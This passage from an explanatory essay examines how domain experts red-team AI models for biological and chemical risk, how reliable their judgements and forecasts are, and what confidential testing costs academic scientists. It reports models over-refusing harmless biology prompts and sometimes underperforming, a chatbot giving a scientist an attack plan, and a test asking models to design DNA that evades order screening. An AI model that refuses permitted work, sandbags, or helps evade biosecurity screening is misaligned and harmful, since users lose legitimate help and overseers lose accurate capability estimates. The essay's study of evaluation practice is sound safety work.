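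The interface also affects what testers can find. API access lets testers who can program send large numbers of prompts, but it is of little use to a biologist who can't program. The ordinary product shows what users will experience. OpenAI also has a platform that displays several answers side by side and asks testers set questions about them. On a platform like this, the technician who knows about hot agar could mark the better of two answers, but might be unable to ask the model how hot the flask should be. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, which they could not have found through a text-only interface.

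Finally, having testers rate one prompt and response at a time works well for a single bad answer, but less well if the danger builds up over 40 messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the format of these records will have to change as conversations become longer and models use more tools.

They also warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can distress testers, and they recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Testers who stop early because of distress will also find fewer problems.

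### Where the collaboration breaks down

Experts may fail to draw out everything a model can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave five biologists with doctorates a partner who specialised in using language models, presumably because it doubted that the biologists alone would show what the model could do. Skill with models is not enough either. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who also took part in red-teaming, found that they needed their scientific knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information.

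Faulty tools can make a model look weaker than it is. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, teams in the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had significant problems that Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A biologist who has never used the software may be unable to tell a tool failure from a model failure, so an engineer should be present to check.

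Engineers can mistake plausible text for sound science. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it made scaling errors of about a factor of ten and gave figures for yields and doses that were guesses. It also dismissed real practical obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily changed its plan. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An engineer who read only the finished plan might rate the model as more dangerous than it was.

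Automated scoring can go wrong in the same way. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of DNA orders. The scoring can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject others that might. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the results are a useful guide and intends to drop the test.

Testing the wrong version of a model is a more subtle failure. Most of the people who tested Mythos 5.1 by hand used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic considers that version representative, but it occasionally refused or underperformed, and its scientific judgement may have been worse than the final model's. This matters because Anthropic relied heavily on the poor judgement as evidence when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the final version, which makes the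 conclusion more credible, but it has not published a comparison of their severity in the two versions.

Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35 to 90 per cent of the questions on two biology tests but scored highly on the ones they answered.

A model's behaviour can also change after its release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered about 37 per cent of harmless biology prompts in October and about 57 per cent in early November. An expert's report on a model's refusals can therefore be out of date within weeks.

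Time before release is often short. After ten working days with Opus 5.5, METR called its evaluation preliminary. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought this level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models, especially if developers have less time to test them. Engineers, too, can fail to get the best from a model. MCNAIR questioned whether Anthropic had given the model enough computing power on an RNA design task, and estimated that the human participants had between two and ten times the model's resources.

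Some findings go unused, perhaps because the developer has already updated the model when the report arrives, or disagrees with the tester about what counts as unacceptable. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations should record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused another. Without such a process, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also argue that people should challenge the assumptions behind a system before it is built.

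Even a good process needs a rule for deciding how serious a finding is. Biology has no agreed numerical threshold, so if a virologist reports that a model saved her a week, nobody knows whether that should delay a release. The three arrangements also differ in who can act on a finding. OpenAI's staff can retrain the model or change its filters. UK AISI's experts may understand the problem better, but they have to persuade another organisation to act.

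### How much do the experts agree?

In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches, a 3 meant help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 meant insights that few experts could offer. Two of the three chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given any model a 4.

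Reporting only the chemists' median (3) or mean (2) would hide their almost complete disagreement. The mean also gives the 0 as much weight as each 3, although failing to get dangerous help is weaker evidence than succeeding. The chemist who gave the 0 may have used the model badly, chosen a harder scenario or had higher standards. The other two may have accepted plausible mistakes. Three ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Anthropic could learn more by having each chemist grade the others' transcripts. If all three gave each transcript similar marks, their original ratings would have differed because of the sessions, not the chemists' standards.

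The biologists who had tested both versions also disagreed with the usual assumption that newer models are more capable, rating Mythos 5.1 as equal to or worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, still treats the newer model as strictly more capable for the purposes of risk assessment. This is a sensible precaution, but it sets aside the experts' comparison because it conflicts with a general expectation. If assessors set aside expert ratings only when they show a decline, the panel can increase the assessors' concern but never reduce it.

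The small number of experts makes such disagreements harder to resolve. MCNAIR calculated that Anthropic's human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and it was concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Mowshowitz says that such decisions are "ultimately" a function of "vibes", although he thinks most turn out well. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic uses written scales and several kinds of evidence. But with so few graders, replacing one could noticeably change the result.

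Graders can also struggle to recognise expertise. In Anthropic's exercise, the five biologists each worked with a language-model expert and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best general team beat one of the plant-disease teams on every measure.

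Anthropic and Frontier Design ran the exercise together and concluded that generalists using the model had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge. The result fits that conclusion, but the graders may instead have missed important differences. The exercise had only five teams and no comparison group without the model, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

### How well do experts predict what models can do?

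Forecasts are a more objective test of expert judgement because researchers can compare them with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that a model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

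The experts had therefore underestimated the models' performance on a written test by at least five years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, the experts made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much models would help. These were the median forecasts of how many novices would finish the three core tasks:

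| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated the novices. Their two medians are 10 percentage points apart, compared with 8 for the superforecasters, so the two groups expected models to add about the same amount. The virologists seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner, as people who have practised a skill for years often do.

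The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists forecast worse than other people. Forecasting is also a different skill from grading. A virologist who wrongly predicts how many novices will succeed may still be excellent at finding the error in a protocol. But a threat model depends on estimates of where an inexperienced person would fail, which is the kind of estimate the virologists got wrong, so organisations should check these estimates against trials wherever they can.

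The two surveys also raise doubts about experts' answers to hypothetical questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the top virology team. By the second survey, a model had done so, yet the median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3 per cent. This suggests that a threshold based on experts' hypothetical forecasts may not match their assessment of the risk once a model reaches it, although the panels were different and safeguards may have improved between the surveys.

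Experts can change their risk estimates in response to evidence. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent.

### What can experts add once models outscore them?

Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the virologists' average. Virologists can still judge the model's work, because they can find faults in a plan that they could not have produced in the same time. Similarly, an editor can notice that a character has vanished halfway through a novel without being able to write a better one.

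Judging long outputs is one task that still needs domain experts. A long research plan has no answer key, so the grader has to decide whether the parts fit together, whether the cited papers support the argument and whether ideas that seem new really are. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, which a reader from outside the field could easily miss.

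Experts also notice what is missing from an answer or a test. In the crop exercise, specialists saw that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways and that combining them involved a trade-off, which the model's answer left out.

Their most valuable contribution may be to choose the threat model. Anterola and colleagues represent some cyberattacks as a chain in which every stage must succeed. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose a project has four stages, and a novice has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of three and a 10 per cent chance of completing the fourth:

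| What the model improves | Calculation | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 7.3% |
| One easy stage, from 90% to 100% | 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 8.1% |
| The hard stage, from 10% to 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 36.5% |

A team that tests only the easy stages could record a perfect score and learn almost nothing about the risk. Engineers can make the test reliable, but they need a domain expert to tell them which stage is hard. The expert's opinion should also be open to challenge, since the virologists overestimated novices by so much.

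### Will automated evaluation replace most of this work?

The main arguments for automation are speed and cost. MCNAIR warns that tests requiring expert judgement may become impractical as development accelerates, particularly if companies use powerful models internally before releasing them. Automated tests also avoid the problem of a three-person panel whose scores split between 0 and 3.

Developers already rely heavily on tests. The biological and chemical capability section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight named tests and no separate red-teaming exercise. Models can also generate attacks and sort the results, and Ahmad and colleagues expect this to save people's time for the areas where it is most useful.

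The main objection is that developers cannot answer the hardest question with the existing automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored above Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on the virology test and on both of the company's long virology tasks, but Anthropic placed it below CB-2, mainly because of weaknesses that people had found by working with it. A developer that used only the automated virology scores would have missed those weaknesses or had to guess at them.

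Better tests could close part of this gap. MCNAIR criticised Anthropic for apparently adding no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, but it also asked the company to recruit more experts. These requests are compatible because experts have to identify the abilities that matter before engineers can automate a test of them. Automation will probably take over most repeated testing of known abilities, while experts spend more time on unfamiliar dangers and on checking the tests themselves. Anthropic's doubts about its DNA-screening test show why experts need to check the tests, since the program could score every design but it took biological knowledge to ask whether any of them would work.

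## What does unpublishable work cost an academic scientist?

A scientist who tests AI models in secret gives up some of the papers, citations and public credit that universities reward with jobs and promotion. The loss is trivial for a professor who spends a few hours a year on the work, but it can be serious for a junior researcher who does it full-time. How much a scientist can recover depends on why the work is secret. For example, a company can waive a confidentiality clause, but a dangerous finding remains unsafe to publish even with permission.

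### What universities reward

Hiring and promotion committees look mainly at a scientist's publications, citations, grants and reputation among colleagues elsewhere. Papers bring citations, both help to win grants, and grants pay for the work behind the next papers. Confidential testing interrupts this cycle at the start, because scientists who haven't seen the work can't cite it or praise it in a reference.

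Suppose a virologist on a four-year contract would normally publish two papers a year. If she spends two years of the contract testing models and publishes nothing from that work, she applies for her next job with four papers instead of eight. If she instead gave five hours a year to OpenAI as a member of its Red Teaming Network, she would lose about 0.3 per cent of her working time, and a hiring committee would not notice the difference.

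Secrecy can also deprive a scientist of credit for being first. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method that three academics in the United States later discovered independently and published. The method is called RSA after their initials, and they won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for it. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. Cocks was a government employee and kept his job throughout, so the case is not evidence that secrecy ends careers.

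All of this is inferred from how universities hire and from evidence in another field. None of it comes from data on what has happened to the academics who test AI models.

### Four reasons for silence

In 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening the chatbot gave him a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen. He described the work in the press but declined to name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. He also asked the New York Times to withhold the pathogen's name and other details in case they inspired an attack, according to The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

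Relman therefore had two reasons to withhold details. If the company released him from the agreement, he could name the chatbot, but he presumably still wouldn't name the pathogen. He is an established professor, so his account is better evidence of the restrictions than of their effect on a career. A postdoctoral researcher in his place could have put little more on her CV than "tested a model for an AI company".

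Classification and the simple preference of a client or government can also keep work unpublished. Each reason calls for a different remedy:

| Reason for silence | Example | Who can lift it | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Relman cannot name the chatbot | The company that hired the tester | Publication rights or a time limit, agreed before the work starts |
| Information hazard | Relman withholds the pathogen's name | Nobody, until the danger has passed | Redaction, harmless stand-ins or managed access |
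| Classification | A test draws on intelligence about a weapons programme | The government that classified the intelligence | An unclassified version, or reviewers with clearances |
| A client's or government's choice | Officials tell a testing centre to stop publishing | The client or the officials | A duty to publish, or public pressure |

It is easy to give a false reason for not publishing. A company that dislikes a result can call it hazardous, and a scientist who signed a restrictive contract may cite national security instead because it sounds more dignified.

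### What developers let their testers publish

When OpenAI recruited its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that membership would not restrict them from publishing their own research. But members do their testing under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI warned that projects often "remain confidential for an indefinite period". It added that it had published many red-team findings itself, in system cards and blog posts. A chemist's finding may therefore be published, but in a company document that she can't list among her own papers.

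In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work in academic publications if the use is not commercial, it discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit its review to those two grounds or set a deadline for an answer.

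The definition of confidential information removes much of what the clause allows. It covers OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the assessor produced by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed date of publication, so an assessor can sometimes publish by waiting for the release. But the definition also covers individual versions of a model, and the version most useful to a virologist is usually one that answers harmful requests, which OpenAI does not offer to the public. What she learns from that version would stay confidential even after the ordinary one is released.

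Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends most confidentiality two years after disclosure but protects trade secrets as long as they remain secret. Two years of confidentiality matters little to a professor but can last an entire postdoctoral contract. One of the contracts also makes its own terms confidential, so a scientist who signed it might need OpenAI's permission to show a promotion committee why she has a gap in her publications.

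OpenAI's biology bounties are stricter. In the GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to the company. Participants in the permanent programme that followed must also sign an NDA. The winner of a biology bounty may have nothing to publish, whereas many security researchers have built their reputations by publicly describing software flaws after they were fixed.

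| Arrangement | What the tester can publish | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Her own research, but not project work under NDA | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's contracts with assessors | Non-commercial academic work without confidential information | OpenAI, by written approval |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Nothing that the NDA covers, including findings | OpenAI |
| METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 | A summary that Anthropic could review and edit | METR and Anthropic |
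| SecureBio's reports on models | Unfavourable findings too, without hazardous details or business secrets | SecureBio, after the developer's comments |
| UK AISI's post for a virologist | Some work, within classified constraints | The institute |

Organisations seem to get better publication terms than individuals. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI's models after OpenAI reviewed the reports. A developer that wants a respected evaluator to return has some reason to offer reasonable terms, but a single toxicologist has much less bargaining power. When OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try biological scenarios on GPT-5, it reported the exercise in its own system card.

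The AI Security Institute lists "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" among the benefits of its post for a virologist. In the same advertisement, it asks for someone comfortable working within classified constraints where necessary. An applicant cannot tell how often those constraints will prevent publication or external collaboration, and should ask at interview what the team's biologists have published in the past two years.

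### The halt to CAISI's reports

Scientists in government can also lose the chance to publish after taking the job. By May 2026 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to a NIST statement quoted by The Machine Herald (2026). On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order.

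One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

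Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides under the order when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But he asked both officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

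In August, Ro Khanna, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block on reports. Khanna (2026) was most concerned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer published such findings.

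The halt was not complete. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, states that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released after the order: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 covers the model's abilities, security and safeguards. NIST lists no assessment of an American model from the same months. The assessments it lists from the year before the order also seem to be of Chinese models, so most of the 40 evaluations had probably stayed private even before the order.

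The results CAISI still publishes suggest that it withholds others more to protect confidentiality than because they are dangerous. The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gave average hacking scores for leading American models as a comparison, so officials evidently did not consider every such score too dangerous to release. American developers let CAISI test models before release under negotiated agreements, whereas it needs nobody's permission to test a model that is already public. Neither danger nor confidentiality explains the missing findings on propaganda, because knowing that a chatbot repeats party slogans would not help anyone build a weapon, and the models concerned were public. If Khanna's information was correct, officials chose to omit those findings and could reverse that decision.

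Legal pressure has achieved little so far. The administration finalised its framework for testing new models in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

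A government employer can change its publication policy before an academic finishes a research project. A biologist who joined CAISI in the spring of 2026 hoping to publish on American models could have lost that chance by the second week of June, with no change to her contract.

A scientist's reputation might also suffer if readers suspect that politicians edited a report with her name on it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that someone could alter or mute the findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

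### Remedies that return some of the credit

Redaction works well when the sensitive material is not the main finding. METR's public report on GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR listed these omissions in reply to a reader and wrote that none had affected the report's conclusions or tone. Such a list takes almost no effort to write and lets readers judge how much they are missing. It would help less with a virology paper whose main result is the dangerous step.

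Harmless stand-ins avoid much of the problem because they leave less to redact. Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI planned to use substitute tasks and materials in their study of how models affect laboratory work, R&D World reported. The laboratory described the collaboration publicly in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Its scientists also published their small trial with harmless bacteria under their own names. The paper's second author, Tara Harvey, is a research technologist. Technologists do much of the practical work in biology but are often only thanked in the acknowledgements.

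Hong and colleagues could publish the design and results of their laboratory trial under their own names, even though the models had no biology filters, because the tasks were harmless and an advisory board had approved publication. Other scientists have since reanalysed the data and disputed the explanation, and this kind of attention builds an academic career.

That team planned to publish from the beginning. An expert who has spent an afternoon questioning an unreleased model cannot turn her notes into a comparable paper.

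Large groups can share authorship. The paper on the WMDP benchmark has several dozen authors, and readers can't tell who wrote which question. This protects people who might not want the public to know that they understand a particular weapon, but it also makes it hard for a committee to see what each person did. Particle physicists, who sometimes publish with thousands of co-authors, address this with reference letters that explain each person's part. A biologist could ask the project's leader for a similar letter.

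Developers can also thank people by name. OpenAI did so for the experts who tested GPT-4 in 2023, and added that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans for the model. An acknowledgement proves that an expert took part and may bring her further invitations, but it carries little weight in an application for a professorship because it does not show how good her contribution was.

Closed peer review would address that weakness. Reviewers who have clearances or have signed the same NDA read the full work and then state publicly how good it is. OpenAI used a similar procedure to review its own work on the open-weight model gpt-oss. Over several weeks it shared its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A university could use this procedure to judge a scientist's work.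 There is a precedent in Britain, where the 2021 national assessment of university research accepted confidential reports written for outside bodies as evidence of quality.

Scientists on secondment keep their university jobs. The US National Science Foundation has long borrowed academics to help run its grant programmes, and UK AISI also takes secondees. A virologist who returns to her university after a secondment will have fewer recent papers than the colleagues who stayed. Universities could compensate by giving her extra time before a tenure decision, as many already do after parental leave.

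None of these remedies works if a government prefers not to publish, so scientists also need a rule that makes publication the normal outcome. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default and disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. Officials have not settled how this should apply to dangerous abilities. A summary of discussions published by the AI Security Institute describes the tension between openness about methods and the risk that others will reproduce a worrying ability as an open question.

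Governments can still publish their methods while withholding results. The American centre has issued draft guidance on evaluating uplift, and the public can comment on it until 22 February 2027. Staff can discuss such guidance at conferences, though agencies usually publish it in their own name.

### Why scientists accept these terms

Some scientists lose very little by doing work they can't publish. A tenured professor already has a secure job, and a retired weapons inspector or a hospital doctor may never have depended on papers. Developers also pay for the work, and full-time posts at the American companies pay well.

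Influence may matter more than money. The assessors of gpt-oss persuaded OpenAI to change how it estimated the worst harm someone could do with the model. Few academic papers change a company's decision within weeks of being written. UK AISI's virologist would have a say in what the government tests. The institute also offers freedom from commercial pressure, funding for conferences and five days a year for learning.

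Early access to models is also attractive, since a biologist who has worked with an unreleased model learns what the technology can do before her colleagues do. But she may not be free to use that knowledge. One of OpenAI's contracts bars assessors from using confidential information for anything except their work for the company, although they can ask permission to publish. If she finds that a model is unexpectedly good at some kind of analysis, she may have to wait for its release before building a research project on it.

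Experts can gain recognition privately. Members of the Red Teaming Network could discuss practices and findings with one another, so an expert could become known among the people most likely to hire her for similar work. If she wants to make this work her career, her reputation in that small group may help her more than another paper would. It would help her much less if she later applied to a university whose hiring committee had never heard of the group.

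Restrictions on publishing are hardest on postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, who need papers most and have the least power to negotiate. They also spend most of their time at the bench, so they often have the most current practical knowledge. Before the work starts, a developer could agree with them on a short public description that gives the subject, the time spent and the kind of judgement the scientist provided. It could also promise to answer any request for permission to publish within a month of receiving it. Neither step would reveal anything about a pathogen or an unreleased model.
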